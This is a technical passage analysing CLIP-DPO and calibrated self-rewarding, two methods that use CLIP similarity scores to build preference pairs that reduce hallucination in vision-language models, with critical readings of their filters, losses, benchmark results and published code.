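The images come from the supervised fine-tuning data of the MobileVLM-v2 models. The largest parts are SBU, a collection of captioned web photographs (845,000 images), LLaVA's two pretraining sets (595,000 and 558,000), and SAM, a segmentation dataset (570,000). COCO contributes 118,000. Ouali and colleagues use only the images, not the accompanying text. They avoided new image sources because these might have biased the results.

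MobileVLM-v2 models then caption each image in response to five different prompts, one of which asks for the setting and any visible characters or objects. Varying the prompts makes the captions differ, which matters because near-identical captions could not be usefully ranked. Five captions per image come to more than 14 million, so using small models keeps the compute manageable.

A text-only language model, a variant of Mistral 7B, then uses the captions to write two questions about each image, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. It has no access to the image, so if a caption mentions a dog that isn't there, the "right" answer may mention it too.

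### What each filter guards against

| Filter | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Keep only some of the images of text | They get the highest similarity scores and would be over-represented |
| Drop captions that score below 28.0 | Both captions of a pair might describe the image badly |
| Drop long captions | CLIP learned mainly from short texts |
| Drop questions that score below 25.0 | Generic questions would fit almost any image |
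| Drop questions whose right answer scores low | The language model may have got the answer wrong |
| Require a score gap above 2.0 | A smaller gap may be noise |
| Require captions of similar length | The policy might learn to prefer a length |
| Keep only the pair with the largest gap per image | The scorer's ranking should be clearest there |

Ouali and colleagues identified images of text by writing ten descriptions for each of four categories (text, people, objects and scenes) and assigning every image to the category with the closest embedding. Without this step, images of text would pass the threshold of 28.0 more easily than other images, regardless of caption quality.

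The same threshold also tends to remove images that CLIP recognizes poorly, because even accurate captions for them get low scores. These may include images of the unusual objects on which the policy most needs correction. Because the long captions are gone, the policy trains mostly on short ones. Invented objects are most common in the later parts of long descriptions, so any improvement there depends on the policy generalizing from short captions.

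A minimum gap of 2.0 also gives less protection than it seems to when one picks the two captions with the largest gap out of several. Suppose five captions are equally accurate and their scores differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is then 2.3 points, which is above the minimum. With ten captions, it is 3.1. Noise this large is conceivable because the scorer is sensitive to harmless rewording, and a pair that passes because of it teaches the policy to prefer certain phrasings.

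As in the toy model, the minimum gap will remove most pairs that differ only by a swap, and choosing the largest gap favours pairs that differ in their main objects. (A later method, *DA-DPO*, instead gives less weight to pairs with a large gap.) Ouali and colleagues compare different scorers and losses but don't test the filters one at a time, so it's unclear which ones the method needs.

### One photograph through the pipeline

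One example is a photograph of a market. The language model's first question, "What is the central focus of the image?", has a similarity score of 15.0 and fails the filter. The second, about the type of market, scores 26.7 and passes. A simple text rule then turns this question and its right answer into a rough caption, "type of market is depicted in the image a fruit and vegetable market". The caption scores 29.1, so the question and both its answers enter the training data.

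For question pairs, the scorer checks only whether the right answer fits the image, and the preference comes from the language model. This filter would therefore miss cases where the "wrong" answer is also true. Scoring both answers and requiring a gap, as with captions, would catch some of them.

For the caption branch, suppose the models wrote the five captions below. The captions and scores are invented.

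| Caption | Similarity score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A market stall with red apples and green peppers | 33.1 | preferred |
| A long caption about the stalls, the customers and a woman in an apron | 32.5 | dropped as too long |
| People shopping at a fruit and vegetable market | 31.6 | not in the chosen pair |
| A woman selling bananas at an outdoor market | 30.4 | rejected |
| A display of flowers outside a shop | 27.2 | dropped, below 28.0 |

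Three captions remain, and only the first and fourth differ by more than 2.0 points. If there are no bananas at the market, training on this pair correctly makes the policy less likely to mention them. But if the apples are green and the peppers red, the preferred caption contains a swap error, and training makes that error more likely along with everything else in the caption.

Some of the published pairs have little to do with hallucination. In one, the preferred caption is "An Apple computer with a laptop computer sitting on a desk" and the rejected one mentions a laptop and a desktop computer on a desk. Both captions could be true, but the preferred one names the brand, so the pair rewards being specific.

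The filters leave 750,000 pairs, of which 50,000 are question pairs. The other 700,000 are caption pairs, one per image, so they cover about a quarter of the original images.

### Training and the choice of loss

Ouali and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B and the 1.7B, 3B and 7B versions of MobileVLM-v2 on these pairs for one epoch. The learning rate started at $5\times10^{-7}$ and fell to zero. The MobileVLM-v2 models used 256 pairs per update, so an epoch took about 2,900 updates. LLaVA needed batches of 64 to fit into the memory of eight A100 GPUs, so its epoch took about 11,700 updates.

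CLIP-DPO also tests other losses on the 1.7B model. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, SLiC uses a hinge loss, and KTO treats each response as good or bad on its own instead of comparing two.

Before preference training, the 1.7B model scored 81.4 on AMBER, 35.8 on image classification and 64.2 on the general benchmarks. The table shows how many points each loss added or took away.

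| Loss | Change in AMBER score | Change in image classification | Change in general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | +3.9 | +7.9 | −0.4 |
| IPO | +2.2 | +4.7 | +0.3 |
| KTO | +2.1 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.3$ | +1.9 | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| SLiC | +1.8 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| DPO with label smoothing, $\beta=0.3$ | +1.7 | +4.9 | +0.3 |

(The starting figure of 35.8 for classification is the mean of the nine results that Ouali and colleagues print for this model. They give 33.9, which is also the figure in the earlier comparison of scorers.)

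Plain DPO with $\beta=0.1$ raises the AMBER score most, but it also lowers the average on general benchmarks most. The alternatives raise the AMBER score about half as much, and KTO, IPO and label smoothing slightly raise the average on general benchmarks. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

Label smoothing deserves a closer look, since its purpose is to cope with wrong labels. It assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed, here 10%, and mixes the two possible labels accordingly:

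$$\mathcal L=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

With smoothing, the margin stops growing at $\log 9\approx2.2$ even if every label is right. If 20% are wrong, smoothing lowers the margin at which training settles from 1.39 to 1.05. It weakens the policy's preference on every pair by the same amount and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Where more than half are wrong, the margin still has the wrong sign. With $\beta=0.3$, smoothing did no better on AMBER than plain DPO with the same $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, its averages were nearly the same as plain DPO's on classification (43.2 versus 43.7) and on the general benchmarks (63.9 versus 63.8).

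### Results on AMBER

The main competitor in the comparison is HA-DPO, from *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In HA-DPO, the policy describes 2,000 images from Visual Genome, and GPT-4 uses the dataset's human annotations to correct the descriptions. GPT-4 then rewrites both the original and corrected descriptions in the same style. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this rewriting, the policy learned the difference between GPT-4's style and its own during DPO, and eventually began repeating the same word or sentence. HA-DPO uses about 16,000 pairs, including question pairs.

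| Policy | CHAIR | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination | $F_1$, yes/no questions | AMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| with HA-DPO | 7.2 | 33.6 | 19.7 | 80.5 | 86.7 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 3.7 | 47.8 | 16.6 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.2 | 38.9 | 10.8 | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 | 38.7 | 11.1 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
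| with CLIP-DPO | 4.7 | 41.5 | 13.1 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 | 38.9 | 10.4 | 74.1 | 84.9 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.0 | 38.0 | 10.1 | 80.5 | 88.3 |

LLaVA's CHAIR score fell by more than half, while coverage fell by only 6% of its original value, so LLaVA did not simply stop mentioning objects. Shorter descriptions could still explain part of the improvement, because cutting the last sentences removes more false objects than true ones.

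The paper's text describes two results as better than its table shows. It reports that LLaVA's AMBER score improved by 7.8 points, compared with 3.2 for HA-DPO, but LLaVA's scores in the table differ by 6.1. (LLaVA's original CHAIR score is also 7.8, so this may be a copying error.) The text also says that LLaVA with CLIP-DPO outperforms Qwen-VL, which was trained on far more data, but Qwen-VL's AMBER score in the table is 0.1 higher, at 89.7. LLaVA with CLIP-DPO does have the better CHAIR score, 3.7 against 5.5.

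Since the AMBER score is the mean of two halves, one can work out how much each contributed:

| Policy | Change from descriptions | Change from yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +2.05 | +4.10 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | −0.20 | +4.20 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | +0.05 | +1.80 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | +0.20 | +3.20 |

For the MobileVLM models, nearly all of the gain came from the yes/no questions, and in the 1.7B model this gain offset worse descriptions. The 3B model also hallucinated in more of its descriptions than it did before training, though it covered more of what was in the images. Training therefore helped these models mainly at answering questions, which is odd because captions make up 93% of the pairs.

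### Better answers, or more answers of "no"

A policy can raise its $F_1$ on AMBER by answering "no" more often. Accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ together reveal whether this happened. If $q$ is the share of questions whose true answer is "no", the share of wrong answers is

$$1-A=q\left(1-2R+\frac{R}{P}\right)$$

The original LLaVA had 72.0% accuracy, 93.2% precision and 62.4% recall, which gives $q\approx0.66$. The other policies in the table give the same value to within half a percentage point. So the correct answer to about two-thirds of the questions is "no", and a policy that always answered "no" would get an $F_1$ of about 80, higher than LLaVA's 74.7.

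With $q$ known, one can calculate how often each policy is right on either kind of question:

| Policy | Right when the answer is "no" | Right when the answer is "yes" | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 62% | 91% | 77% |
| with HA-DPO | 98% | 9% | 54% |
| with CLIP-DPO | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 52% | 92% | 72% |
| with CLIP-DPO | 65% | 84% | 74% |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 66% | 89% | 77% |
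| with CLIP-DPO | 72% | 86% | 79% |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 61% | 94% | 77% |
| with CLIP-DPO | 71% | 90% | 80% |

After CLIP-DPO, LLaVA answers "no" to about 64% of the questions, up from 44%. Its accuracy rose by 19 points on questions whose answer is "no" and fell by 21 on those whose answer is "yes". Overall accuracy still rose from 72.0% to 77.8% because "no" is the more frequent answer, and there is no sign that the model became better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The MobileVLM models' mean accuracy across the two kinds rose by two or three points, so some of their gain may be real, although correcting a tendency to say "yes" too often can also raise this mean.

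POPE offers an independent check because the correct answer to half of its questions is "yes". LLaVA's POPE score went from 85.9 to 85.8, and the scores of the three MobileVLM models changed by 0.0, +0.4 and −0.6. POPE tests only whether objects exist, so it would miss any improvement in answers about attributes, but existence is what the scorer detects best. The fall in LLaVA's CHAIR score is therefore much better evidence for CLIP-DPO than the overall AMBER score.

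Ouali and colleagues don't report AMBER results separately for existence, attributes and relations, so it is unknown whether the scorer's weakness on relations affected the trained policies.

### Other gains and costs

CLIP-DPO made all four policies better at classifying images. For this test, the policy describes the main object, SigLIP's text encoder embeds the description, and the class name with the most similar embedding counts as the answer. Over nine datasets, LLaVA's average rose from 41.5% to 47.3%, and that of the 7B MobileVLM from 41.6% to 54.5%. HA-DPO left LLaVA's average about where it was. (Ouali and colleagues print averages for three of the untrained policies that are between 1.5 and 1.9 points lower than the mean of their nine results, which makes the gains look larger.)

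The largest improvements came on narrow categories. On Oxford Flowers, the 7B MobileVLM rose from 11.5% to 35.8%. This is consistent with the Apple computer pair. Among true captions, a contrastive scorer tends to give a higher score to the one with the more specific name, and the policy learns to use such names. Ouali and colleagues tested with SigLIP to avoid using the kind of model that had made the labels. But SigLIP was also trained to match images with web captions, so it may still give higher scores to more specific names.

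Most of the declines were in two of the four policies, the 1.7B model and LLaVA. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, the 1.7B model dropped from 52.1 to 47.8. LLaVA lost 1.8 points on TextVQA, 2.7 on GQA (questions about objects and their relations) and 42 on the perception part of the general benchmark MME, where it had scored 1,511. The larger MobileVLM models lost at most 0.2 points on TextVQA and GQA. All four policies improved on ScienceQA, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Reducing the number of text images may have contributed to the loss on TextVQA, though that would not explain why the 3B model did not have a similar loss.

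### Whose captions LLaVA learns from

Ouali and colleagues state in their abstract that CLIP-DPO needs no other external vision-language models, and elsewhere they describe it as ranking the policy's self-generated captions. Both claims are partly true of the MobileVLM models, which learn from captions by their own model family. They are not true of LLaVA, because the only dataset the paper describes consists of captions by MobileVLM-v2. The question pairs also depend on an external language model, though the method does not use any paid service.

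Where the responses come from may determine how well DPO works. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO can hardly teach a policy to give a response that it would never have produced itself. They call a response *on-policy* if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, and *off-policy* otherwise.

Their argument starts from the objective behind DPO, which is to maximize a reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between policy and reference. This divergence measures how far two probability distributions are apart:

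$$D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If the policy gives a response a positive probability, the divergence grows without limit as the reference's probability for that response approaches zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can never learn a response to which the reference gives a near-zero probability.

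A language model gives every text some probability, so "never" is too strong, but the obstacle is real. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If a preferred response has a log-probability of −60 under the reference, raising its probability to 1% requires an $r/\beta$ of about 55, which is a reward advantage of 5.5 when $\beta=0.1$. By the earlier formula for reversed labels, DPO reaches a margin that large only if fewer than one label in 250 is wrong.

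The gradient makes this problem worse. Suppose training raises the preferred response's log-probability from −60 to −40 and leaves the rejected response's unchanged. The margin is then 2, and the pair's weight factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. The pair now has much less effect on training, even though the policy will still practically never write the preferred response.

To test this in practice, Yang and colleagues took 200 responses that GPT-4V had substantially revised and found that plain DPO hardly changed the probability LLaVA gave them. Their method, OPA-DPO, first fine-tunes the policy on the revised responses and on reference answers, which makes these on-policy, and then runs DPO. With 4,800 examples, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination to 11.6%, compared with 22.6% without the fine-tuning step.

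That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the extra fine-tuning step also gives the model more training on correct answers. Fine-tuning alone lowered the share from 34.7% to 23.2%. If fine-tuning and DPO each independently removed a fixed proportion of the hallucinations, together they would lower the share to about 15%. The observed share is lower, at 11.6%, and the difference is larger for the 13B model (12.8% observed, 18.5% expected). So fine-tuning seems to make DPO more effective, but by less than the simple comparison suggests.

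### Why LLaVA improved anyway

CLIP-DPO improved LLaVA's descriptions far more than those of the MobileVLM models, even though on this account LLaVA should have benefited least, because a different family of models wrote both captions in every pair.

One reason is that LLaVA had more to correct, with a CHAIR of 7.8 where the others started between 3.8 and 4.8. Another is that a caption can be on-policy for LLaVA even if another model wrote it. MobileVLM's captions are short and plain, and both model families use the same CLIP image encoder and were built in part on the same data, so LLaVA may well assign these captions a high likelihood. One could check this by comparing the length-corrected likelihoods LLaVA assigns to these captions and to its own.

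Taking both captions of a pair from similar models also helps. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, DPO went wrong because only one response in each pair had GPT-4's style. CLIP-DPO largely avoids this, although a milder version could arise if the scorer usually rated the larger MobileVLM model's captions above the smaller one's.

An explanation less favorable to CLIP-DPO is that LLaVA partly learned to imitate MobileVLM. MobileVLM's descriptions cover fewer objects and contain fewer hallucinations, and LLaVA's moved closer to them on both measures. However, LLaVA still covers 47.8% of the annotated objects, well above MobileVLM's roughly 39%. Training LLaVA on the same pairs with random labels would settle the question. Any improvement that remained would come from exposure to the captions, and only the rest from CLIP's ranking.

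### Comparisons since 2024

No other group appears to have repeated the CLIP-DPO experiment. *DA-DPO* includes CLIP-DPO in its comparison, with the same figures that Ouali and colleagues published. Yang and colleagues leave it out of their comparison, and so does *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025), which compares its method with eight others.

The method most similar to CLIP-DPO is CHAIR-DPO, introduced in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025). LLaVA itself generates two responses to each prompt, and an object detector lists what is in the image. The preferred response is the one with the lower share of mentioned objects that are not on the list. Tied pairs have no meaningful label, so Compagnoni and colleagues discard them, which removes nearly 90% of the data.

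The table compares these methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B, using the half of AMBER that tests descriptions. RLAIF-V, which Yang and colleagues retested, also has the policy generate both responses. *AdaViP* (2025), which reuses RLAIF-V's data, identifies the judge as LLaVA-Next 34B.

| Method | Writer of the responses | Source of the labels | Training examples | CHAIR | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
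|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-DPO | MobileVLM-v2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 DFN | 750,000 | 3.7 | 47.8 | 16.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta=0.3$ | the policy | object detector | 70,000 | 3.2 | 47.4 | 16.2 |
| RLAIF-V | the policy | LLaVA-Next 34B | 16,000 | 3.0 | 50.4 | 16.2 |
| OPA-DPO | the policy and GPT-4V | GPT-4V | 4,800 | 2.2 | 47.9 | 11.6 |

CLIP-DPO does nearly as well as CHAIR-DPO and RLAIF-V, which is respectable for labels from such a small model, but it uses 11 times as many pairs as CHAIR-DPO and 47 times as many as RLAIF-V. On-policy responses or more accurate labels could explain the difference. CHAIR-DPO also benefits from training on nearly the same measure that the benchmark uses. More recent work relies more on the policy's own responses. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), for example, trains LLaVA-1.5 7B on 5,200 self-corrected pairs.

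Figures from different groups need some caution, and HA-DPO is an example. Ouali and colleagues report that it has a coverage of 33.6%, with hallucinations in 19.7% of descriptions. When Yang and colleagues retested the released model, they found 52.1% and 35.6%, about the same as LLaVA without any preference training. Compagnoni and colleagues report 49.8% and 30.9%. The yes/no results from Ouali and colleagues also look odd, since they imply that HA-DPO answers "no" to 96% of AMBER's questions. A model that answered "no" that often could not have scored the 84.3 they report for HA-DPO on POPE, and Zhao and colleagues found that it answers "yes" to about half of POPE's questions. Something probably went wrong when Ouali and colleagues ran HA-DPO on AMBER. CLIP-DPO still has the lower CHAIR, since the three groups put HA-DPO's between 6.7 and 7.8. But the often-quoted difference in AMBER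 score, 89.6 against 86.7, is weak evidence of which method is better.

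## Combining similarity with the model's own likelihood: calibrated self-rewarding

Unlike CLIP-DPO, calibrated self-rewarding (CSR) has the policy generate both responses in every pair and uses the policy's own likelihood to help rank them. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, adapted the idea from text-only language models, where *self-rewarding* means that one model both generates responses and judges them. A vision-language model may ignore the image both when generating a description and when judging it, so CSR corrects the model's judgement with a similarity score.

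Some evidence suggests that the two signals complement each other. In the probe that preceded CLIP-DPO, LLaVA's likelihood favoured the original caption over 88% of the captions with altered relations, a kind of error that CLIP often misses. CLIP, in turn, corrected most of the cases where LLaVA had assigned a high likelihood to an invented object. Whether a weighted sum keeps the strengths of both signals depends on how they are scaled, which the published description of CSR leaves unclear.

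### From sentences to preference pairs

CSR builds responses one sentence at a time. The policy proposes several first sentences for an image and prompt, and each sentence $s$ gets two scores. One is its likelihood under the policy, the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$R_T(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(r_t\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

The other, $R_I(s)$, is the similarity score, with negative values set to zero. The reward is a weighted sum of the two:

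$$R(s)=\lambda\,R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)\,R_T(s),\qquad \lambda=0.9$$

The search keeps the sentences with the highest and lowest rewards, and the policy generates another round of candidates to continue each of them. An ordinary beam search would drop the low-scoring sentences, but CSR keeps them because it also needs a bad response to reject. Once the responses are complete, CSR adds up each response's sentence rewards. It uses the response with the highest total as the preferred response and the one with the lowest total as the rejected response.

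Zhou and colleagues ran the search with five beams and a penalty that pushes groups of beams towards different wording. They also capped each new sentence at 74 tokens so that it would fit within CLIP's input limit. CSR can therefore use long descriptions, which CLIP-DPO had to discard. However, CLIP scores each sentence without its context, so the score can't reflect that "It" in "It is wearing an orange vest" refers to the dog.

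For LLaVA-1.5, the scorer is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which contains the policy's own image encoder. The training data are about 13,000 images with prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, which ask for detailed descriptions or complex reasoning. DPO then trains the policy through LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The new policy writes new responses to the same images and prompts, and the cycle repeats. Three rounds of fine-tuning took about 3.5 hours for the 7B model and 5 for the 13B model on one A100.

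Since the policy writes both responses, the pairs are on-policy in Yang and colleagues' sense. Using 500 samples from LLaVA-1.5 7B, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the preferred responses into bad ones and compared the likelihoods that LLaVA assigned to these and to its own rejected responses. The likelihoods separated GPT-4's bad responses from the preferred ones more clearly than they separated LLaVA's own rejected responses. Zhou and colleagues take this as partial support for the view that pairs with GPT-4's bad responses are less useful for training.

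### A reference model that moves

Each new round of CSR uses the previous round's policy as the reference. The loss therefore no longer keeps the policy near its starting point, and shifts in the same direction add up across rounds.

Under the earlier formula for reversed labels, a round with 20% of labels wrong settles at a margin of 1.39, so three such rounds would add up to 4.16. But a scorer's systematic errors accumulate too. At the error rate that Kargi and colleagues measured for false additions, one round would multiply the odds of the version with the false object by about 45, and three rounds would multiply them by about 90,000. In practice, this growth stops only after the policy has learned the error, when it mentions the chair in every description of a kitchen and so no longer produces pairs that differ in the chair.

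### Two sentences and three ways to scale them

In this example, the scores are invented and the two candidate sentences for the photograph of the dog are assumed to have 12 tokens each. "A black dog in an orange vest is standing on grass" has a similarity score of 30.0 and a likelihood of 0.004. "A black dog in an orange vest is chasing a ball" has a lower similarity score, 29.2, but the policy assigns it a likelihood of 0.020, five times as high.

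| Scaling | Standing on grass | Chasing a ball | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 27.0004 | 26.2820 | standing |
| Plain cosine in place of 100 × cosine | 0.2704 | 0.2648 | standing |
| Plain cosine, and likelihood averaged per token | 0.3331 | 0.3350 | ball |

In the last row, the likelihood is the twelfth root of the product, which is 0.631 for the first sentence and 0.722 for the second.

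As printed, the formula gives the likelihood almost no influence. $R_I$ can reach 100, while $R_T$ cannot exceed 1 and is usually tiny for a whole sentence. With $\lambda=0.9$, the likelihood adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so if two sentences differ by more than 0.11 points in similarity, the one with the higher similarity always gets the higher reward.

Zhou and colleagues cannot have used the formula as printed. They report average rewards between 0.455 and 0.507, whereas the printed formula gives about 27 for a single sentence and over 100 for a description of four or more. Changing $\lambda$ also mattered a great deal in their experiments, but it should hardly matter under the printed formula, which would rank the two sentences above by similarity even with $\lambda=0.1$. The scales of the two scores must therefore have been much closer to each other. However, none of the three versions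 in the table gives rewards near 0.5, so there was probably some further normalization.

The public code doesn't settle the question. The Hugging Face repository *CSR_LLaVA_1.5_13b_1Iteration*, by charlesdj with contributions from Yiyang Zhou, includes the script that samples responses but none that computes the calibrated reward. The sampling script ranks unfinished responses by the language model's beam score alone, and the lines that would pass CLIP to the search are commented out. At least in this version, similarity did not guide the search from sentence to sentence the way the paper describes. It could only have been used to score the finished responses.

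The beam score also differs from the product in the formula for $R_T$. The beam search in MindNLP, a port of the library that the script uses, divides the sum of the log-probabilities by a power of the length. With an exponent of 1, this is the average log-probability per token, which corresponds to the likelihood in the last row of the table, where the version with the invented ball wins.

Adding up the sentence rewards also favors longer responses, because each extra sentence raises the total if every reward is positive. With the printed formula, five sentences with a similarity score of 28 each get a total of about 126, while four with a score of 31 each get about 112. Rewards near 0.5 look more like an average over sentences, which would remove this bias. Anyone reimplementing CSR needs to choose the scaling deliberately, and a simple option is to standardize both scores over the candidates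 for the same image and average over sentences.

### Results by round

Zhou and colleagues measured CHAIR on 500 COCO photographs. Round 0 is the policy before training.

| Round | 7B: captions with an invented object (%) | 7B: invented share of objects (%) | 7B: length | 13B: captions with an invented object (%) | 13B: invented share of objects (%) | 13B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 14.9 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 14.1 | 89.7 |
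| 1 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 6.1 | 82.6 | 36.0 | 7.8 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 83.3 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 107.8 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 5.9 | 81.3 | 27.4 | 7.4 | 112.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 82.1 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 102.4 |

The 7B model made four-fifths of its three-round improvement in the first round. With 500 captions, a rate of 21% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the changes between later rounds are too small to judge individually, although for the 7B model they all go in the same direction.

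Shorter captions explain only part of this. The 7B model's captions became about 8 words shorter in the first round (assuming Zhou and colleagues measure length in words). When Li and colleagues prompted LLaVA for longer answers, the share of captions with an invented object rose by a little over one point per word, so 8 words might account for 10 of the 22 points. After the first round, the 7B model's captions grew slightly longer while the hallucination rate kept falling. The 13B model's captions became 20% longer over three rounds, and the share with an invented object still fell from 48.3% to 28.0%. This is better evidence against brevity as the explanation than anything in the CLIP-DPO results. A coverage figure like AMBER's would strengthen it, because a model can lengthen a caption with remarks about the atmosphere that name no objects.

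POPE accuracy rose much less, from 85.9% to 87.0% at 7B and to 87.3% at 13B. Accuracy and $F_1$ together show that the 7B gain came from objects that were present. The policy recognized about 79% of them, up from 76%, while its accuracy on absent objects slipped from 96% to 95%. It therefore answered "yes" a little more often, the opposite of what happened to LLaVA's AMBER answers under CLIP-DPO. The 13B model improved slightly on both present and absent objects.

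GQA covers relations, which CHAIR and POPE do not, and the score on it changed by only 0.3 points at 7B and 0.4 at 13B. CHAIR and LLaVA's instruction data both use COCO photographs, so the CHAIR results provide little evidence about unusual objects.

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 worked in CSR even though using a version of that scorer in CLIP-DPO made MobileVLM worse on AMBER. The two results use different measures, and CSR's likelihood term and on-policy responses may also have helped. CSR also reduced invented objects more than CLIP-guided decoding, which used the same 336-pixel scorer and had a similar starting point.

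### Similarity alone and likelihood alone

Zhou and colleagues also trained the 7B model with each score alone and with three values of $\lambda$. They summarize performance as an average of twelve benchmark figures. One can reproduce every average they print for the successive rounds by dividing MME's perception score by 16 and its cognition score by 4, and subtracting each of the two CHAIR values from 100. The same formula gives averages for the three values of $\lambda$.

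| Weight on similarity | Captions with an invented object (%) | POPE accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 48.8 | 85.9 | 66.61 |
| 0 (likelihood alone) | | | 68.46 |
| 0.1 | 40.8 | 86.9 | 69.31 |
| 0.5 | 28.2 | 86.9 | 70.77 |
| 0.9 | 21.0 | 87.0 | 72.09 |
| 1 (similarity alone) | | | 67.49 |

The ablation lists an average of 72.39 for the full method, which is its score after five rounds. After three rounds, the score was 72.09. The difference is small, but if the single-score versions ran for only one round, it would be fairer to compare them with CSR's 71.02 after its first round.

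The average rises from 66.61 to 72.09, and more than half of that gain comes from the two CHAIR entries. The average therefore largely measures invented objects in captions, so a method that only reduced these could look like a general improvement.

Similarity alone adds 0.9 points to the average and likelihood alone adds 1.9, but together they add 5.5. Even a small weight on the likelihood seems to matter a lot, since removing it by raising the weight on similarity from 0.9 to 1 lowers the average by 4.6 points. A plausible reason is that the search selects sentences with extreme scores. If it used only similarity, it would favour sentences that pile up words matching the image, whether or not they read well or answer the prompt, and DPO would teach the policy to write like that. A small weight on the likelihood would rule out the strangest of these sentences. This is a guess, and no CHAIR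 figure is available for similarity alone to show whether the loss is in hallucination or in other abilities. Still, the result suggests that a raw similarity score is unlikely to work well as the only criterion in a search this aggressive. CLIP-DPO works without a likelihood term, but it picks from five ordinary captions and filters them heavily.

### How much the scorer adds

Comparing CSR with the self-rewarding method that Yuan and colleagues designed for text-only models best isolates CLIP's contribution. In this baseline, LLaVA generates two responses to each prompt, is then prompted to pick the better one, and is trained on its own choices with DPO. The baseline uses the same images and prompts as CSR but no CLIP score.

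| Policy | 7B: captions with an invented object (%) | 7B: average | 13B: captions with an invented object (%) | 13B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 66.6 | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Self-rewarding | 24.0 | 70.3 | 37.0 | 69.4 |
| CSR, three rounds | 21.0 | 72.1 | 28.0 | 72.0 |

At 7B, self-rewarding without CLIP achieves 89% of CSR's reduction in captions with an invented object. The 3-point gap is 15 captions out of 500, which could easily be chance. At 13B it achieves 56%, and the 9-point gap is probably real, since it is about three standard errors. On POPE, CSR is ahead by 0.1 points at 7B and 0.7 at 13B.

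The experiments with $\lambda$ seem to contradict this, because raising the weight on similarity from 0.1 to 0.9 halved the 7B model's hallucination rate. But with a weight of 0.1, the policy learns mainly from its own likelihood, and 40.8% of its captions still contain an invented object. The same model does far better when it reads two responses and chooses between them. Likelihood is evidently a poor measure of whether a description is true, as Deng and colleagues also found during decoding. At 7B, then, CLIP mostly makes up for a weak self-reward, and a better self-reward reduces hallucination nearly as much without CLIP.

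The two methods differ in more than the scorer, which limits this conclusion. Self-rewarding compares two ordinary samples, while CSR searches for a very good and a very bad response, so some of CSR's advantage may come from the search. It is also surprising that a 7B model could halve its hallucination rate by choosing between two of its own descriptions. Shorter captions might explain part of that effect, but Zhou and colleagues report lengths only for CSR. Running CSR with LLaVA's explicit choice in place of the likelihood would separate the contributions better, as would a run with random labels.

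Among the other benchmarks, CSR's advantage is clearest on LLaVA-W, which has 60 questions about 24 images. Self-rewarding lowered the 7B model's score there from 63.4 to 61.2 and the 13B model's from 70.7 to 65.6, while CSR raised them to 71.1 and 74.7. At 7B, this small benchmark accounts for almost half of CSR's lead in the average.

The pairs changed during training. The average reward of the preferred responses rose from 0.489 in the first round to 0.504 in the second and barely moved afterwards. The gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank by about a quarter in the second round, from 0.033 to 0.025. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage because pairs that are harder to tell apart make training more demanding. But if the scorer is noisy, a smaller gap also means more wrong labels. CSR has no minimum gap, so it keeps pairs however close their scores are.

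### What Theorem 5.1 assumes

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding a similarity score helps in a simplified model where images, prompts and responses are vectors. The correct response is a linear function of the image $x_v$ and the prompt $x_t$, plus noise. The policy's response has the same form but uses the wrong weights, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The policy's likelihood for a response falls with the squared distance between that response and the policy's usual one, $V_1x_v+V_2x_t$. The similarity score is an inner product of embeddings.

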